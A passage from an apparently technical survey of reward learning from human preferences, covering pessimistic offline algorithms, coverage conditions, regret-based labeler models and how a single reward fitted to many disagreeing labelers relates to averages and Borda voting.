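If developers know the transition probabilities, they can compute the average summed features $\Phi_\pi$ of any policy $\pi$. The policy's value is $\theta^{*\top}\Phi_\pi$, so choosing a policy is like choosing one action in a bandit. The pessimistic algorithm works as before, and the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues becomes

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le2f\,\|\Phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

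where $f$ is the right-hand side of the estimation bound and $v$ is now a reference value for the summed features.

In the yard example, suppose labelers have compared only runs A and B, but so many times that we know A is exactly 1 point better. A third route has four coins and no puddles, which makes it 3 points better than run B under the true reward. The labels don't establish this. If $\theta$ can have a length of up to 4, a coin could be worth $-1.4$, and the third route could be 4.1 points worse than run B. With run B as the reference, the pessimistic algorithm therefore chooses the route of run A, which is certain to be 1 point better than run B but is 2 points worse than the third route under the true reward.

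Pessimism also makes planning harder. For a known reward, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backward from the last step. The uncertainty penalty depends on the features of the whole run, so it can't be written as a sum over steps, as dynamic programming requires. In a small MDP, a convex optimization solver can still maximize the worst-case value, because that value is a concave function of how often the policy visits each state and action. With very many states, developers need approximations.

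### Rewards that depend on the whole run

A sum of rewards over steps can't express every preference. A labeler may like a story because the ending fits the beginning, which separate scores for each sentence wouldn't capture. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any reward $R(\tau)$ between 0 and $R_{\max}$ for a whole run. They assume only that the true reward belongs to a class $\mathcal F$ the developers have chosen, such as the functions a given neural network can represent. The best action may then depend on the whole history so far, so the policy has to take it into account.

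When rewards are not described by $d$ features, the theory needs another measure of how many rewards the data must rule out. Zhan and colleagues use the *bracketing number*. A bracket is a lower and an upper limit on the choice probabilities for every pair of runs, and its width is the gap between the limits, summed over the two possible answers. The bracketing number $M(\epsilon)$ is the smallest number of brackets of width $\epsilon$ such that each reward in $\mathcal F$ has its choice probabilities inside at least one bracket.

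For example, if a single pair of runs has a reward gap between $-2$ and 2, labelers prefer the first run between 12% and 88% of the time. A bracket of width 0.1 covers 5 percentage points, because the difference between its upper and lower bounds is counted once for each of the two possible answers, so 16 brackets cover the whole range. For ten unrelated pairs, $16^{10}$ brackets are enough, and the logarithm is ten times as large. For linear rewards, $\log M(\epsilon)$ is at most of order $d\log(BHL/\epsilon)$, so it plays the role that $d$ played before.

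Their algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps.

1. Find the reward in $\mathcal F$ with the highest likelihood.
2. Keep every reward in $\mathcal F$ whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of this maximum, where $\zeta$ is a constant times $\log(M(1/n)/\delta)$.
3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over the rewards that remain, measured relative to the average reward of a reference distribution $\nu$ of runs.

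The second step needs neither features nor a covariance matrix. When 7 of 10 labels favor one item, setting $\zeta$ to 2 gives a set of reward gaps from $-0.46$ to 2.4, which is close to the usual 95% interval. When all 10 labels favor it, the set contains every gap above 1.5. The estimate would be infinite without a bound, but the lower end of the set is still informative, and a cautious policy depends mainly on that end.

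With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{c\,C_{\mathcal F}}\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log(M(1/n)/\delta)}n}$$

for any target policy $\pi$, where $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the logistic slope at a gap of $R_{\max}$. Writing $\Delta=R^*-R$ for the error of a candidate reward, the coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\mathcal F}=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{R\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi,\,\tau'\sim\nu}[\Delta(\tau)-\Delta(\tau')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[(\Delta(\tau)-\Delta(\tau'))^2]}}\right\}.$$

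The numerator is the error in the target policy's value relative to the reference. The denominator is the typical error on the pairs that labelers compared.

The proof first shows that the true reward is probably in the set. Every other reward in the set predicts the labelers' choices almost as well, with a mean squared error of order $\log M/n$. Dividing by the slope turns errors in probability into errors in reward gaps, and $C_{\mathcal F}$ turns these into an error in the policy's value. If $\nu$ is the distribution of one of the two compared runs, then with high probability the learned policy is also at least as good as the behavior that produced those runs.

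For linear rewards, the result matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. The third step of FREEHAND is hard to compute for a general class. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood constraint with a penalty, then alternating gradient steps on the policy and the worst-case reward. This is feasible with neural networks, but the guarantee applies only to an exact solution.

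### Why covering every step is not enough

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include a reward for every step, it is usually sufficient that each state and action of the target policy appears often enough in the data. Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories can require much more. Suppose the data come from a policy that picks one of two actions at random for 20 steps, and the best policy always takes the first action. About half of the trajectories contain the right action at any given step, but only about one in a million contains it at all 20 steps.

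How much this matters depends on the reward class. The table gives $C_{\mathcal F}^2$ with the random policy as the reference. This factor multiplies the number of comparisons needed.

| Reward class | Unknown numbers | $C_{\mathcal F}^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One weight for the number of times the run takes the first action | 1 | 10 |
| A separate weight for the first action at each step | 20 | 10 |
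| A separate score for every run | about 1 million | about 520,000 |

If rewards add up over steps, we can learn what each action is worth from labels on imperfect runs and infer that the perfect run is best without seeing it. Labels on other runs give no information about the perfect one if any run can have any score. Zhan and colleagues proved in 2023 that in this second case the worst-case loss must grow with the square root of the trajectory-level ratio (about a million here). FREEHAND has nearly the same dependence on this ratio and on $n$.

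Summed rewards don't always solve the problem. Zhan and colleagues constructed an example with one state and two actions, A and B, in which only the last two steps matter. In one world, A earns 1 each time and B earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Half the runs in the data take A and then B, and the other half take B and then A. Every run therefore earns a total of 1 in both worlds, so comparing the runs can't show which world produced the data.

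Each action appears in half the data at each step, so per-step coverage is good. But every run in the data earns exactly 1 in either world, so labelers always face a tie and are equally likely to favor either run. The best policy earns 2 by taking the good action twice, and any policy's losses in the two worlds add up to 2. Every policy therefore loses at least 1 in at least one of the worlds, however many comparisons the developers collect. If the data included a reward for each step, a single run would be enough to tell the worlds apart.

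The random policy in the table does not have this problem because it chooses its actions independently at each step, so the totals vary. In the construction, a good action at one step always comes with a bad one at the other. One remedy is to collect runs that break this pattern. If labelers compared a run that takes the first action twice with one of the existing runs, the majority vote of 11 labels would identify the right world about 95% of the time.

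### Unknown transitions

When developers don't know how actions lead to new states, they have to estimate that as well. Zhan and colleagues fit the transition probabilities by maximum likelihood, using the state changes in the compared runs. They keep all sufficiently likely transition models and choose the policy with the best worst case over rewards and transitions together. This adds a term of order

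$$HR_{\max}\,C_P\sqrt{\frac{\log(HM_P/\delta)}n}$$

to the loss, where $M_P$ is the largest bracketing number of the transition models at any step. $C_P$ measures how well the data cover the states and actions of the target policy at each step. Per-step coverage is enough here because the data show every transition directly, whereas a label gives only the result of a whole run.

Transitions can also be learned from runs that nobody has labeled. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) separate this data from the comparisons. Their motivating case is medical treatment, where a hospital may have many treatment records but little clinician time to compare them. Their bound is the sum of a transition term, which shrinks with the number of recorded transitions, and a reward term, which shrinks with the number of comparisons. More comparisons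 are of little use once the reward term is the smaller of the two.

Pace and colleagues also propose showing labelers simulated runs from the learned transition model. Their algorithm simulates policies that could still be optimal, so the labels help to choose among them. In their experiments, this worked better than asking labelers about recorded runs. However, a poor transition model may produce runs that could never happen.

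Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) also simulate runs in *LEASE*, but they label them with the reward model and keep only pairs on which its predictions are confident and consistent. They report that this method performs comparably to a baseline while using fewer human labels. The model-generated labels contain no new evidence about what people want, so they can't correct a reward model that is confidently wrong.

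### Parameter error for nonlinear rewards

FREEHAND's guarantee concerns the policy's value and doesn't show whether a neural network's parameters approach their true values. Zhu and colleagues' nonlinear bound (2023) contains a term that never shrinks. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this term under additional conditions.

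The term comes from the curvature of the loss. For a nonlinear reward, the Hessian includes the average of each comparison's prediction error multiplied by the second derivative of its reward gap. Zhu and colleagues replace this average with its largest possible size. Chen and colleagues use the fact that prediction errors at the true parameters have mean zero, so positive and negative errors largely cancel and the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The parameter error then falls at the usual rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

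The theorem requires a smooth reward function, a class that contains the true reward, a small enough $B$ and a large enough $n$. The comparisons must also provide information about every direction in parameter space. This condition uses the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the parameters in place of the feature difference, and requires the average outer product of these gradients to have a smallest eigenvalue $\kappa > 0$.

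These conditions exclude many real networks. A constant in the output layer cancels in every comparison, which is enough to make $\kappa$ zero. In a network with rectified linear units, doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights leaves every reward unchanged, which also makes $\kappa$ zero. Swapping two hidden units leaves the rewards unchanged too, so the true parameters are not unique unless $B$ is small enough to rule out such alternatives. The theorem therefore suits small adjustments of an existing network better than training one from scratch.

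The bound can also require a very large $n$. If the second derivatives can be as large as 1 and $\kappa=1$, the bound applies to a network with 84 parameters at $\delta=5\%$ only when there are more than 11 million comparisons. For linear rewards, Chen and colleagues describe their bound as tighter because the older one contains $\lambda B^2$. That advantage is small, since $\lambda$ can shrink as $n$ grows.

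A second version of the theorem uses the gradients at the estimated parameters, which developers can compute. It leads to a rule for collecting data by choosing the pairs that most increase the smallest eigenvalue. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using a network with 84 parameters and no output constant. Labels came from the true reward. After 100 initial samples, the reward model predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random samples raised this to 77%, while adding 50 samples chosen by the rule instead raised it to 96%. This is encouraging, but the test covered one small task, had no human labelers, and used far fewer comparisons than the theorem requires.

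### Comparing single actions

Labelers can also judge one decision at a time. A chess teacher might look at a position and say which of two moves is better, taking into account what each leads to. The standard model for such labels uses the *optimal Q-function* $Q_h^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acting optimally afterwards:

$$P(a\succ a'\mid s)=\sigma\big(Q_h^*(s,a)-Q_h^*(s,a')\big).$$

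If $Q^*$ is linear in known features, maximum likelihood can estimate its weights, and Zhu and colleagues prove the same error bound as for a contextual bandit. Taking the action with the highest estimated $Q^*$ in each state then gives a policy without planning or knowledge of the transitions. The labels leave a constant undetermined in each state, but this doesn't affect which action is best there.

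Maximum likelihood estimation from action comparisons works well if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space. If they don't, pessimism is hard to add, because it requires a lower bound on the value of each candidate policy, and the labels reflect only the value of each action when followed by optimal behavior. Suppose a left door leads to a room with two switches, where one earns 10 and the other nothing, and a right door earns 5. Labelers prefer the left door because they know which switch to press. A policy that goes left but presses the wrong switch earns nothing, and the comparison of the doors contains no information about that policy's value. Zhu and colleagues left open the problem of how to add pessimism in this setting.

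Zhan and colleagues avoided pessimism by assuming that near-ties are rare. Under their *soft margin* condition, in the states the best policy visits, an inferior action is within $\alpha$ of the best one with probability at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^\beta$. They estimate the *advantage* $A_h^*(s,a)=Q_h^*(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_h^*(s,a')$, which is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones, and take the action with the highest estimate. With $n$ comparisons at each step, the loss falls as $n^{-\beta/(\beta+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

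This exponent comes from balancing two sources of mistakes. Near-ties, where the gap is at most $\alpha$, have probability of order $\alpha^\beta$. For larger gaps, a mistake requires an estimation error of about $\alpha$, which has probability at most of order $1/(n\alpha^2)$. Setting the two equal gives the rate. If every inferior action is worse by at least some fixed amount, $\beta$ is infinite and halving the loss takes twice as many comparisons. It takes four times as many at $\beta=2$ and eight times as many at $\beta=1$, so the method beats the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate only when $\beta>2$, meaning near-ties are quite rare.

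The data must cover the states that the best policy visits, but need not cover every state. In those states, one of the compared actions must sometimes be the best one, and the other must range over all actions. If both actions are chosen at random from ten, and the states come from running the best policy, the coverage coefficient is at most 10.

The main advantage of comparing actions is the smaller reward gap. In a maze where each step has a reward of -1, two trajectories can differ by 100 in total reward, but a single wrong step usually lowers the total by only 2, because the agent has to step back. At a gap of 2, the inverse slope of the logistic function is 9.5, regardless of the horizon. If one wrong step can ruin the whole trajectory, as near a cliff, the gap may be as large as between whole trajectories. Labelers also have to know what optimal play would look like after each action,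 which is difficult outside games and simple tasks.

### Do people judge runs by summed reward?

The likelihood for comparisons of trajectories assumes that labelers add up the rewards they see. Suppose each step in a maze has a reward of $-1$, and labelers compare a clip of three steps toward the exit with a clip of three steps away from it. Both sums are $-3$, so the model predicts an even split, although most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

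The main alternative is that people judge clips by *regret*, the amount lost by not acting optimally. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages, so

$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\sigma\Big(\sum_hA_h^*(s_h,a_h)-\sum_hA_h^*(s_h',a_h')\Big).$$

The clip toward the exit has a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 6, 2 for each wrong step. The model predicts that labelers choose the first clip 99.8% of the time. For single-step clips that start in the same state, the model is the same as the $Q^*$ model for actions.

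Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, tested the summed-reward and regret models on human preferences in a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and the rewards fitted with it led to policies that matched people's interests more closely. The researchers also proved that unlimited data from the regret model is enough to recover a reward equivalent to the true one, while the summed-reward model does not guarantee this in several settings.

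The objection has less force for complete runs. When transitions are deterministic, the advantages along a clip sum to

$$\sum_hA_h^*=\sum_hR_h+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_1),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under optimal play. If two complete runs start in the same state, the last two terms are the same for both, and the models give identical predictions. This covers the usual comparison of two full responses to one prompt. The models differ for clips that stop partway, and also when chance matters, since regret doesn't penalize a good decision for bad luck.

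Even for clips, fitting summed rewards to regret-based labels may do limited harm. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues argued that the fitted function then approximates the advantage, and found that using it as a reward is not particularly harmful if developers avoid one pitfall. This can work because, as the formula for the sum of advantages shows, the advantage is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential, so both have the same best policy. The pitfall is that clips of equal length leave the per-step constant undetermined. If the fitted values for good actions come out slightly above zero, an agent that can continue indefinitely may get a higher return by never finishing.

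Another reply is to change how labelers choose. Christiano and colleagues told their labelers to judge only events they saw in the clip, which encourages them to ignore what might happen afterward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in three human studies, in which they showed people the quantities behind a preference model, trained them to follow it, or changed the wording of the question. All three brought people's choices closer to the intended model. Influencing labelers may be easier than fitting regret, which requires solving the MDP again for each candidate reward to find $V^*$.

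The regret model also has a weakness, because $V^*$ assumes that the agent will act optimally after the clip ends. Suppose a clip ends with a car speeding toward a narrow gap. A labeler who expects skilled driving may approve, and one who expects a crash will not, even if both want the same things from the car. If labelers judge actions by what the current policy would do next, maximum likelihood estimates that policy's advantages instead of the optimal ones. Acting on this estimate should improve the policy but may not make it optimal. The labels also go out of date as the policy changes, so a dataset collected over several rounds of training can mix judgments about different policies.

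Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) take a more radical approach in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, assuming neither a reward function nor Bradley-Terry choices. They treat training as a game between two language models, with a KL penalty, and look for a policy whose responses people consistently prefer to its opponent's. This allows for cyclic preferences. Developers who want to keep a reward can instead let it depend on the whole run, as Zhan and colleagues do. They then don't have to assume that rewards add up across steps, but they may need much more data. In the 20-step example, the coverage factor rises from 10 to about 520,000.

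## What one reward fitted to many labelers converges to

Every guarantee so far assumes that one true $\theta$ underlies all the labels. Suppose instead that each labeler $u$ follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly with their own parameter $\theta_u$, and that a randomly drawn labeler judges each comparison. *Pooling* fits one reward to all the comparisons without regard to who made them. The pooled estimate still converges as data accumulate, but usually not to the labelers' average reward.

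### Averages of logistic curves

For a pair with feature difference $z$, the share of the population's choices that favor the first action is

$$p(z)=\mathbb E_u\big[\sigma(\theta_u^\top z)\big].$$

A pooled Bradley-Terry model predicts $\sigma(\theta^\top z)$ with a single $\theta$ for all labelers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that in general no single reward can reproduce the average of different labelers' preference probabilities. Suppose half the labelers like long answers, with a reward gap of 4 between long and medium and another 4 between medium and short, while the other half don't care about length. The population then prefers long to medium 74% of the time, and medium to short at the same rate. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these two rates predicts 89% for long over short, but the true rate is 75% because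 the indifferent half splits evenly.

The same thing happens whenever labelers care about a feature to different degrees. Let the reward gap for labeler $u$ be $w_u t$, where $t$ is the difference in the feature and the weights $w_u$ take a few different positive values. Near $t=0$, the log odds of the population's choice rise with $t$ at a rate equal to the average weight. At large $t$, nearly all choices of the worse action come from the labelers with the smallest weight, so the log odds rise at a rate equal to that weight. If the population's choices followed a logistic curve, the log odds would rise at the same rate for all $t$.

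The model can be checked without knowing who the labelers are, because Bradley-Terry log odds must sum to zero around any cycle of items. In the example, the sum is $1.05+1.05-1.10=1.00$. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applied this check to human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and found cyclic patterns larger than sampling noise would produce. Xing attributes the cycles to people overlooking some differences more easily than others, so they don't prove that the voters want different things.

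### The limit of the pooled estimate

As $n$ grows, the average loss approaches its expected value, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_z\big[h(p(z))\big]+\mathbb E_z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,\sigma(\theta^\top z)\big)\big].$$

Here $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a label, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Only the second part depends on $\theta$. The pooled estimate therefore converges to the parameter $\theta^\dagger$ whose predicted choices are closest to the population's choices in average KL divergence, provided a unique finite minimum exists. Setting the gradient to zero gives

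$$\mathbb E_z\big[\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top}z)\,z\big]=\mathbb E_z\big[p(z)\,z\big].$$

The predictions match the choices on average along each feature, but they can be wrong for every individual pair.

The usual large-sample theory still applies around $\theta^\dagger$. If the pairs are random draws, the error has covariance of about $H^{-1}VH^{-1}/n$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the expected loss at $\theta^\dagger$ and $V=\mathbb E[(y-\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top}z))^2zz^\top]$. With one shared reward, $V=H$ and the covariance reduces to the earlier $H^{-1}/n$. More data shrink the error around $\theta^\dagger$ but do not change the distance between $\theta^\dagger$ and the average parameter $\bar\theta=\mathbb E_u[\theta_u]$.

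### A minority with strong preferences

That distance can be large enough to reverse a choice. Suppose 30% of labelers prefer A to B by 4 points and 70% prefer B to A by 1 point.

| | Reward gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of labelers | 4 | 98.2% |
| 70% of labelers | −1 | 26.9% |
| Whole population | 0.5 on average | 48.3% |
| Limit of the pooled estimate | −0.07 | 48.3% |

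The average reward favors A by 0.5, but the pooled estimate favors B. A labeler with a gap of 4 already chooses A 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change the data. Even if the minority preferred A by 1,000 points, labelers overall would choose A only 48.8% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the loss in average reward has no upper limit.

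Collecting more comparisons makes the mistake more likely. If each comparison comes from a new labeler, the pooled estimate favors B about 60% of the time after 100 comparisons, 85% after 1,000 and 99.97% after 10,000.

Adding labelers doesn't help either. If a fixed panel makes a very large number of comparisons, the estimate ranks A above B only when the minority makes up more than 32.4% of the panel. By chance, the minority exceeds that share in 42% of panels of 40 people, but in only 5% of panels of 1,000, because a larger panel represents the population better. The pooled estimate for the whole population ranks B above A.

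No other method can recover the average reward from these choices alone. If every labeler preferred B by 0.07, the data would look the same, but the average reward would favor B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved more generally that when labelers choose without noise, any deterministic method given unlimited anonymous comparisons will rank the average reward incorrectly for some population.

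It is debatable whether the average reward is the right target. Bradley-Terry rewards are measured in units of each labeler's own noise, so a gap of 4 may reflect careful judgment rather than strong feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the case for the average with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, but the few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

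### How much each labeler counts

With several features, Aouad and colleagues calculate each labeler's influence on the limit. They assume that the feature differences are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts for Gaussian variables, then gives

$$\mathbb E_z[\sigma(\theta^\top z)z]=\mathbb E_z[\sigma'(\theta^\top z)]\,\Sigma\theta.$$

Applying this to both sides of the condition for $\theta^\dagger$ and cancelling $\Sigma$ shows that

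$$\theta^\dagger\propto\mathbb E_u[w_u\theta_u],\qquad w_u=\mathbb E_z[\sigma'(\theta_u^\top z)].$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is largest when a choice is uncertain, so decisive labelers get less weight. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, a labeler whose parameter has length 1 gets a weight of 0.207, and one whose parameter has length 4 gets 0.091. The second labeler, whose preferences are four times as strong, moves the estimate only 1.8 times as much.

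As a labeler's preferences become extremely strong, their weight $w_u$ falls to zero, but their contribution $w_u\theta_u$ approaches a length of 0.40, about twice that of a labeler with a parameter of length 1. Pooling therefore caps the influence of these labelers but doesn't remove it, just as each labeler in the 30/70 example has at most one full vote. Aouad and colleagues write that such labelers are ignored in the limit, but this is true only of their weight.

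### A compromise that pooled data can't identify

Pooling can lose information even when it gets the average right. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a population whose two halves have opposite preferences.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one half | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward for the other half | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

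The population splits evenly on every pair, so the pooled reward is the same for all three actions. In a finite sample, chance decides which action gets the highest estimate. Two times out of three, that action is A or C, and half the population gets a reward of 0, whereas B would give everyone 0.5. A population that was indifferent among the three actions would produce the same data, so developers can't tell from pooled choices that B is a compromise. If the data record which half each labeler belongs to, developers can estimate two rewards and choose B with a rule that protects the worse-off half.

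The example requires B's value to be exactly halfway between the extremes. If B were worth 0.8 to both halves of the population, labelers would prefer it to either alternative 57% of the time, and the pooled estimate would rank it first.

Pooling can even favor a compromise that has a lower average reward than the alternatives. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of labelers assign a reward of 4 to a long summary, 1 to a medium one and 0 to a short one. Another third assign 4 to the short summary, 1 to the medium one and 0 to the long one. The rest assign 1 to the medium summary and 0 to the others. The average reward is 1 for the medium summary and 1.33 for each of the others, but labelers prefer the medium summary in 50.3% of comparisons with each alternative, so it comes first in the pooled ranking.

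### The Borda count

The *Borda count* of a response is the chance that a random labeler prefers it to a random alternative. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when each response has its own score, the pooled reward ranks one response above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count.

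The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give any response any score. A small penalty on squared scores guarantees a finite minimum. The theorem covers only the order of the responses, not the size of the reward gaps between them.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the version without the penalty. At the minimum, each response's predicted win rate again equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate of a response with reward $r$ against a random opponent $b$ is $f(r)=\mathbb E_b[\sigma(r-R(b))]$, where a response compared with itself counts as a tie. Since $f$ is increasing and the same for every response, a higher win rate means a higher reward.

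This ranking can differ from the majority's choice. Consider a population with four fixed rankings.

| Share of labelers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 48% | A, B, C |
| 28% | B, C, A |
| 12% | B, A, C |
| 12% | C, A, B |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, but B beats C with 88%. The Borda counts are 60% for A, 64% for B and 26% for C. If we set the score of C to zero, the pooled scores are 1.10 for B and 0.99 for A, so B comes first even though a majority prefers A to B.

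If the labelers in the first row claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers who understand the procedure therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Without the penalty, finite scores require Ford's condition that no group of responses wins every comparison against the rest. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) found that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of preferences in OpenAI's CoVal dataset meet this condition. They also caution against treating direct preference optimization as Borda voting. The two give the same ranking when every labeler ranks all responses and the reference policy is uniform. But as a rule for assigning probabilities to responses, direct preference optimization violates two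 conditions on what should happen when new voters join, both of which the standard probabilistic version of Borda satisfies.

The Borda result also fails when the reward is linear in a limited set of features, because changing the score of one response then changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that the pooled reward can then rank one response below another even when every labeler prefers the first. This can't happen with Gaussian feature differences, because $\theta^\dagger$ is then a positively weighted sum of the labelers' parameters, so it keeps any preference they all share. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the loss can restore agreement with unanimous preferences.

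### The choice of pairs changes the limit

If all labelers share one reward, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the estimate converges but not its limit, as long as the pairs cover every relevant direction. If their rewards differ, the choice affects the limit too. In the example with four rankings, A moves ahead of B if the pair A–B makes up more than 41% of the comparisons instead of a third. Adding a near-copy of B that labelers can't distinguish from B also puts A first, with a Borda count of 60% against 59.3%. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues regard near-duplicates as a particular problem for reward models.

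Xing shows that when choice rates are near 50%, the pooled reward is approximately the weighted least-squares fit to the population's log odds, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons.

A small change in sampling can reverse a close ranking. Shirali and colleagues consider two equally large groups and three responses. One group assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. When the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two appear equally often, the pooled estimate also ranks the second response first. When the third makes up 4%, the estimate ranks the first response highest, because it does better against the third response than the second does.

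They found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then compared the average reward with the Borda count. The answer "not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the next most negative answer, which was no group's first choice, had the highest Borda count under uniform sampling. Moderately varying how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. The rewards came from a choice model fitted to survey answers, so the result shows that realistic disagreement can cause the problem, but not how often it occurs in reward training.

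### The Sign Estimator

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, treat the loss function as a choice of voting rule, so changing the loss changes the limit. The Sign Estimator of Aouad and colleagues replaces the log loss with a count of wrong predictions. For a linear reward, it looks for the parameter of length 1 that agrees with the most labels:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{sign}}\in\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(2y_i-1)\,\operatorname{sign}(\theta^\top z_i).$$

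The method assumes that labelers' parameters are distributed symmetrically around their average $\bar\theta$, so $\theta_u-\bar\theta$ and $\bar\theta-\theta_u$ have the same distribution. By symmetry, the population splits evenly on a pair whose average reward gap is zero. Raising the average gap raises every labeler's chance of choosing the first action, so the majority always prefers the action with the higher average reward. The parameter that agrees with the most choices therefore has the same direction as $\bar\theta$.

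The log loss can fail to recover the direction of the average parameter under the same assumption. In a counterexample by Aouad and colleagues, half the labelers have the parameter $(2,-1)$ and half have $(0,1)$, so the average is $(1,0)$. With standard Gaussian feature differences, the first group gets a weight of 0.141 and the second gets 0.207, because the first group's choices are more decisive. The pooled estimate points in the direction $(0.28,0.07)$, which is 13 degrees away from the average.

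Symmetry is a strong requirement. It fails in the 30/70 example, where the Sign Estimator also favors B because 51.7% of choices do.

The method also needs more data. Its error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons instead of four. Earlier estimators with similarly general assumptions had rates like $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so halving their error with 10 features would take about 1,000 times as many. Finding the exact maximum is computationally hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training. The method estimates the direction of the average parameter but not its length. For a linear reward, the direction is enough to find the right family of KL-penalized policies, though developers still have to choose the penalty's strength.

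The researchers tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people. For each one, GPT-4o-mini used a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions to estimate how likely that person would be to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. The researchers then fitted a linear reward to each simulated person and treated the average of these rewards as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average parameters was 63 degrees for the ordinary pooled estimate and 41 degrees for the Sign Estimator. The pooled estimate ranked 12% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8% for the Sign Estimator. When the researchers increased the variance in people's preferences twelvefold, these shares were 18% and 11%.

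The improvement is substantial, especially since the simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the angles exaggerate the practical error. If feature differences pointed equally in all directions, an error of 41 degrees would reverse 23% of pairs, not 8%, so much of the angular error must lie in directions where the responses rarely differ. Some of it may also come from sampling noise instead of pooling. The test also depends on a language model's guesses about people's preferences.

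### Tests on human labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied real labels with a known source of conflict. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, labelers chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, the helpfulness model preferred the harmful response to the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the pooled model.

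They also trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Judging responses by the low end of this range reduced the rate to 13% and accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. The conflict in this dataset comes from giving labelers different instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much labelers disagree when they all receive the same instructions.

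In 2026 Zhou and Biyik tested five active reward-learning methods, including their own, on crowd-sourced labels for simulated control tasks. None predicted held-out labels well, and none did better with actively chosen comparisons than with random ones. But in their main experiments with simulated labels, several had benefited from choosing comparisons by expected information gain.

Zhou and Biyik think disagreement among the labelers is the likely cause, but they didn't test this by fitting each labeler separately. Careless labels, or labelers who don't judge clips by summed reward, could also explain the poor fit. If disagreement is the cause, active selection might not help because it changes the mix of pairs and therefore the limit of the pooled estimate, while random selection keeps the mix on which the test measures accuracy.

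### When pooling is reasonable

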